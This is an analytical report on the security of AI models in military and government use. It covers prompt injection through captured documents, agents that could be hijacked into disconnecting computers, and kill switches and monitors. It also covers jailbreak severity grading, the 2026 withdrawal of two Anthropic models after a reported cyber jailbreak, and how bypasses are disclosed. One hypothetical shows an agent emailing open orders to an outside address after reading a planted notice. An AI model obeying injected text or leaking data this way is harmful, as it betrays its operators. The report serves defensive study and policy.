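During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude within the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military intelligence and targeting. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the command used the system to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the model reads intercepted messages or captured papers, an enemy can influence such a list without logging in to the system, because the enemy wrote those texts and may have written them to mislead.

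Permissions cannot filter out false targets, so catching them depends largely on the people who approve the list. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Ten officers reviewing at once, around the clock, would each have had about 14 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer to the machine. A commander could measure this deference in an exercise by adding false targets to the list and counting how many the reviewers approve.

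In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, set up Task Force Lexington to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and network analyst. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents start in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where people check their actions and retrain them. Over time, the task force lets them work on the Army's part of the military network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says that it limits what each agent can do and that so far none has strayed.

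The command intends to reduce the agents' guardrails step by step. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of what an agent would do when an intruder has written some of the files and log entries it reads. Before its July incident, AISI relied on a similar inference when it left out an instruction that earlier models had not seemed to need. Before each reduction, a red team should attack the agent while it is running with the permissions it is about to receive.

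Project Griffin may eventually give agents more independence. The Army wants a system called IRON to read data from its network sensors, recognise attacks and respond faster than human analysts can. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), IRON would act through existing security tools such as Microsoft Defender. The Army received more than 100 submissions and by October had narrowed the field to two companies.

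Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber programme, told companies in August that the service needs help to keep agents from enlarging its attack surface, the places where an enemy can attack. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said. The worry is justified, because an enemy could exploit any agent that can cut a computer off from the network. The enemy could take control of the agent, or could make a healthy computer look infected so that the agent disconnects it. The second method requires no access to the agent.

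The Army's requirements address part of this problem. Administrators must be able to set the confidence level IRON needs for different responses, stop pending high-level actions within seconds using a "master kill switch", and reverse its commands with an undo function. But an agent can still do damage before the switch takes effect. If it disconnects 20 computers a second and the switch takes five seconds to work, 100 computers will be offline. The undo function can reconnect them, but a unit may already have lost communications when it needed them most. A limit on how many computers the agent may disconnect without approval would contain the damage even if nobody reached the switch in time.

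NATO operators built and deployed agents in the Crossed Swords exercise, Tucker reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026). The exercise took place in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November 2026. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) adds that participants also evaluated their agents and that the exercise emphasised human oversight. Apparently nobody has published figures on how well the agents withstood attack.

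In *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, OpenAI puts NATO's use of its models at up to 300 billion tokens a month, input and output combined. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all would take more than 90,000 people working full time. People can therefore oversee such a system only by checking samples and approving the most important actions.

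### How military use differs from civilian use

Intelligence services collect many documents precisely because an adversary wrote them, so their language models, such as an assistant that summarises captured papers, routinely process hostile text. Public chatbots mostly process text from people who mean no harm.

This makes each alarm more likely to be real. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 documents contain an injection, and that a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would raise about 47 true alarms and five false ones, so reviewers would have good reason to take each alarm seriously. On the public service described earlier, fewer than 2% of the same classifier's alarms were real. But an agency that processes 100,000 documents would still miss about 250 injections.

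State attackers also have more money and more time to prepare than the contestants in the public competitions described earlier. A military buyer should therefore treat those contestants' success rates as the minimum a state attacker could achieve under similar conditions.

Classified networks can also cut a developer off from its own product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the case of Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security users. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

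Such scores offer protection only if someone in the government reads them and can recognise new kinds of attack. A developer with millions of public users will often see new attacks first, and could send examples into the closed network without receiving any prompts in return. The government's staff could then use the examples to test the monitor and search its records.

According to the California court, a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software. To fix a weakness inside the model, the company has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it for use. Public users may therefore get protection against a new jailbreak well before users of classified systems do. An operator can shorten that delay by keeping classifiers and permissions outside the model, where its own staff can change them.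 The frozen model does help testers, because last month's results still describe the model in use today.

Refusals can also obstruct lawful work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. For military customers, Anthropic's usage policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

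A model used for military or intelligence work has to answer requests that a public service would block, so its refusals are less useful for stopping a dishonest analyst. Stopping one depends more on logins, file permissions and logs. The customer also needs to measure how often the model refuses the customer's own lawful tasks, such as analysing an enemy's malware.

### Who controls the safeguards

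In 2026 the Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether the developer or the military should control these safeguards. The Pentagon does not want suppliers to restrict lawful uses, and in January Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the security reasons in a March memorandum, which the California court summarises. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a black box that could contain hidden biases or back doors. He later said that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if the military called in real time to ask for them. Few commanders would accept that requirement during a battle.

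Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused two, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. On surveillance, he wrote that AI can combine scattered, harmless-looking records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up with this. He agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it move to another supplier.

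Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. The court found that the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The limits gave Anthropic grounds to object after a breach, but at runtime they could not stop a customer from ignoring them or prevent an attack through a hostile document.

OpenAI tried to keep technical control instead. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says its February contract allows "all lawful purposes" but leaves the company in charge of its safeguards. OpenAI argues that this protects its limits better than a usage policy would, and that removing technical safeguards is the wrong way to support the military. The table compares this arrangement with the one for Claude Gov before the dispute.

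| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms | In the cloud only, never on a weapon or other field device |
| Training | Anthropic trains each version and the Pentagon tests it | OpenAI trains the models and supplies none without safety training |
| Monitoring | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers |
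| Limits on use | The contract bars two uses | The contract limits uses in weapons and domestic surveillance |
| Developer's staff | No direct view of use | Security-cleared engineers and researchers take part |

OpenAI says it is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons, partly because a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That confidence is too strong, because a model in the cloud could send instructions to a drone by radio. Classifiers are also limited by what the prompt contains. Whether a request to list everyone who visited an address is lawful may depend on an authorisation that is not in the prompt, so a classifier would need access to the record of authorisations to assess it.

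In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court hearing the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's answer that it has no view of deployed models, no technical means of controlling them and no kill switch. In a separate California case over the same dispute, the court found this evidence unrebutted, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

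Before delivery, however, the developer has a great deal of influence. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the military cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought the law covers deceptive sabotage, not restrictions a supplier states openly. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

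The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible, because a developer with no access to a deployed model can still decide how its replacement will behave. According to Lawfare, the government is concerned about undisclosed guardrails built into the product. Testing each version reduces that risk, and the California court noted that the government's record did not explain why such tests would miss hidden biases. But tests cannot rule out hidden biases, because a bias that appears only in rare circumstances could go undetected in every test.

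Whoever controls a safeguard can remove it, so a safeguard run by the military can stop a hostile supplier or a junior insider but cannot restrain the commanders who control it. One run by the developer might restrain them, but a mistake at the company or an intruder in its systems could then block a model during an operation. The military and the developer could share control of a classifier, with the developer proposing changes and the military testing and installing them. This would prevent either from changing it secretly, but would slow urgent repairs.

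The Pentagon objects to developers' safeguards only in some settings. In June, Michael said that companies have a responsibility to be careful about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). He was talking about models that companies release to others, such as Anthropic's Mythos. Wanting strict safeguards on a service that an enemy can use is consistent with wanting direct control over a system that one's own forces depend on.

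### What official rules require

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* applied much of the Pentagon's position to all US national-security agencies. It requires them to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

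OpenAI's agreement is hard to reconcile with this rule, because the company can block a use with a classifier that it runs and updates at its own discretion. The two may be compatible if the government approves the classifier and its major updates in advance. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that its restrictions remained consistent with its principles for such partnerships, which also cover its existing work with the Pentagon. It did not explain how updates to its safeguards would satisfy the memorandum.

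The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", but specifies neither. Officials therefore had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods and baseline security practices for review.

Agencies may have little time to apply those methods. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and that a board can waive testing rules not required by law. In May the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without expanding its capacity for evaluation to match. If each supplier released a new model every three months, evaluators would have to assess 32 models a year, or about one every 11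 days.

The memorandum requires the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to produce the test methods. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore slightly unfair to criticise it for not specifying which office is responsible for assurance, but it does not specify who must stop a deployment when a model fails.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for AI that covers threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage and model tampering. The policy must include standards for testing and monitoring, and the act also calls for security requirements for companies that supply AI to the military. Testers can start from the list of threats, but they still need a pass mark for each one.

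In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 principles require AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and a 2024 directive, JSP 936, governs how defence teams put the principles into practice. Because these qualities must be demonstrable, the team that wants to use a system has to produce evidence of them, and a vendor's assurance that nobody has broken its filter would not be enough.

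The NSA and partner agencies in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice in 2024 on deploying AI systems built by others. They recommend logging inputs and outputs and fully evaluating each new version before using it. An agency that follows this advice may have to miss a 30-day deadline. For agents, the most practical allied advice is still to ask, as David C does, what an attacker could do with the agent's tools. Army Cyber Command could answer that question for each role before assigning an agent to it.

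### Which requirements can be tested

Engineers can test Project Griffin's requirements directly. They can trigger the kill switch while the system is at its busiest and time how long the system takes to stop. They can let IRON change the settings on 1,000 computers, then use the undo function and compare every setting with the original. A red team can check the audit trail by causing a known set of actions and seeing whether the log records all of them, including any taken after the team has gained control of an agent.

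The government can partly test compliance with the rule against outside interference. The supplier's staff can try to stop or alter a deployed system, using every account and connection they hold, while government staff watch. The system fails the test if they succeed. If they can't, the government has evidence about that system, but not about what the supplier might train into the next one.

An agency can test robustness once it specifies the attacker, the number of attempts and an acceptable success rate. For the assistant that reads captured papers, the agency might require that a red team with full knowledge of the design and 1,000 planted documents be able to change the conclusion of at most one summary. Without such specifications, two agencies could test the same model and disagree about whether it is robust.

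Lawful use is the hardest requirement to test, because it depends on who gave an order and under what authority. Testers can at least check that the system refuses to act when the authorisation is missing from the official record. Under OpenAI's July principles for national-security work, government overseers with the right authority, expertise and access should be able to examine high-risk uses, with audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. An agency could test this by having an inspector work out from the logs of a past operation what the model did and who approved it.

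Outsiders can check very little of this. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, OpenAI has published only the parts of its contract that it considers relevant, and there are apparently no public figures on how often red teams have misled Maven or taken over the Army's agents. The Pentagon can reasonably keep successful attacks secret, since an enemy could reuse them, but it could still disclose the kind of attacker it tests against, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Allies and legislators could then judge the standard without learning how to defeat the system.

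## Responding when a safeguard is bypassed

An attacker may still get past the safeguards of a system that has passed every test, so the operator should decide beforehand how to respond. Suppose a clerk at the maintenance office finds that the parts agent read a supplier's notice last night and then emailed a list of open orders to an outside address.

The office first has to confirm the report. Staff can give the same notice to an isolated copy of the agent, but they should repeat the test many times because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. If the attack works in 3% of runs, 20 reruns would miss it more than half the time. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that a report include how often the bad output appears, as well as the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates.

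Next, the office rates how serious the bypass is to decide how urgently to act, and limits access while it works on a repair. For example, it could block all outgoing email but let the agent keep updating delivery dates. The office should also search the logs for similar emails, since this may not have been the first leak. The quickest repair is a rule on who the agent may email, because the office can write that itself, while an improved classifier would have to come from the vendor.

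Retesting starts with the original notice. Testers who know about the repair then try variations on the attack, and staff run ordinary orders to find out what the repair has broken. Finally, the office tells the vendor and any other base that uses the same agent about the bypass.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers receive many reports of jailbreaks and need to decide which to deal with first. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks and scores them on four axes.

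| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
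| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The grader starts with capability gain. If only some of the model's outputs work and it takes an expert to tell which, the grader lowers the score, because the attacker still needs that expertise. If the score is zero, grading ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 ("informational"). Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, up to CJS-4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

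A grader can raise the provisional level but not lower it. One reason to raise it would be that the jailbreak has already exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Another would be that the developer has no quick way to repair it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained access to a vast number of systems whose owners had no defence ready. That jailbreak would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however easily it works. Log4Shell can still harm anyone who never installed the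 fix, but the jailbreak doesn't add to that danger.

This example is easy to grade because everyone agrees on what scanners could do at each date, but baselines for new capabilities will be harder to agree on. Suppose two companies' models can both find a new kind of flaw once someone has jailbroken them. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero and neither company has to respond quickly. Graders can avoid this by counting only what other models do without a jailbreak.

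Discoverability can also change quickly. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, but someone else may find it a week later. Graders should therefore record what the level would be if the technique leaked.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have reported jailbreaks themselves, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers are tempted to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. The CJS floor stops an executive from overruling the total, but a grader can still score an axis too low, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want an independent expert to hear appeals. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would publish how often it did so.

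The industry is still working on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed one in the style of CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

An operator needs a separate grade for its own system. The leaked list of open orders might help an enemy, but it would give a hacker no new capability, so the CJS scale is not useful for grading the leak.

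### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic drafted its scale after a dispute in which the lack of one did harm. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

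Officials gave more than one reason for the directive to suspend access. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and said it understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5.

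David Sacks, a White House adviser, then said publicly that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that the partner was Amazon. A source close to Anthropic denied that Amodei had refused, telling Fox Business that officials had asked the company to pull the model within 90 minutes but had given no details. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

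In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns beforehand (S&P Global, 2026).

These accounts are compatible, since a jailbreak is more alarming if officials already expect foreign intelligence services to use the model. But a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not easily explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. On 26 June the department let named organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Who could obtain the model therefore seems to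 have mattered as well as how well its safeguards worked.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" implies that something had changed, but Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

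### How serious the bypass was

In its post on the redeployment, Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, and three less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the demonstration code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had bypassed the classifiers only for requests within their safety margin, which are probably harmless.

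On that account, the capability gain was zero and the bypass would rate CJS-0. But administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Such a workaround would score high on both capability gain and breadth.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Its comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but a technique demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. An independent tester could check this by trying the technique on flaws that other models cannot find. Without such a test, two honest graders could assign very different levels to the same jailbreak.

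Anthropic responded to the bypass by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not variations an adaptive attacker might try. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may not have been the main reason for lifting the controls.

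Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to new models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks, and share repairs so that officials can test them independently. A new team works around the clock to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, the company says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity.

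Withdrawing a model is the least selective way to limit access, because defenders lose it too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. A military office that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for nearly three weeks, and an allied ministry could have lost it even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an office that had already tested its agent on one of them could have switched the same evening.

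### Reporting a bypass

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software can follow a familiar routine. They report it privately, give the vendor a limited time to repair it, often a few months, and then publish. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has also received reports, coordinated repairs when a flaw affects several vendors, and helped arrange publication.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), the NCSC and the AI Security Institute considered how far this approach could work for AI, through bounty programmes, which pay for reports, and disclosure programmes, which provide a way to submit them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to find and deal with obvious weaknesses before inviting the public, define what counts as a bypass, and make each report easy to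 track and reproduce. The agencies warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

They also left some questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where customers will use the model, and how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models. Software vendors sometimes share a flawed component, but a jailbreak can transfer between models that companies built separately. *Policy Pulse* (2026) therefore treats universal jailbreaks as problems that vendors have to coordinate on, unlike a normal bug, which concerns one vendor.

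Many vendors are not prepared to receive reports of flaws. Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

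OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the confidentiality terms. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's terms make all prompts and findings confidential. Researchers outside these programmes face a legal risk because looking for harmful outputs breaks the developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to sue people who report security flaws in good faith, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks.

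Keeping a jailbreak's details secret is justified while it still works, since anyone who reads them may be able to use it immediately. Secrecy is much harder to justify once the flaw is fixed, or when it stops a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. A ministry using the second company's model might never hear of the problem. It can partly protect itself by requiring its supplier to report every serious bypass to it, whoever found it.

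Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has better terms, although it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Because the weapons programme remains closed, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the channel in response to pressure in June.

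They propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics on how long repairs take. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. A clearing house would help most with jailbreaks that work on many models, but it would need strong security because it would hold a collection of working attacks that an intelligence service would want to steal.

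### Repairing hosted and open-weight models

All these arrangements assume that someone can make the repair. The developer of a hosted model can, because users send requests to computers that the developer or its partners control. A new classifier installed there checks every later request, and users cannot switch back to the old one. The developer can also search its records for anyone who used the jailbreak and close their accounts.

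Model copies on closed networks, such as Claude Gov, may get the fix later than the public service. Until they do, publishing the jailbreak could endanger their users.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot update or withdraw copies people have already downloaded. If it releases a safer version, an attacker will keep the old one. Anyone running the model can also leave out a classifier the developer supplies. *Policy Pulse* points out that capable open-weight models also lead to uncontrolled fine-tuned versions, which the original developer may not know about.

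An organisation that runs an open-weight model can still repair its own deployment. If the maintenance office used such a model, it could add a classifier, tighten the agent's permissions and install a newer version as soon as testing was complete. These changes would protect the office against a hostile supplier, but they would not stop a stranger from using another copy to write malicious code.

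For that kind of misuse, the last chance to act is before release. The developer should test the model with its safeguards removed and decide whether it would accept anyone having that version. Publication also changes how graders score later jailbreaks of other models. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that makes a hosted model find the same kind no longer adds much capability, so it scores lower on Anthropic's scale.
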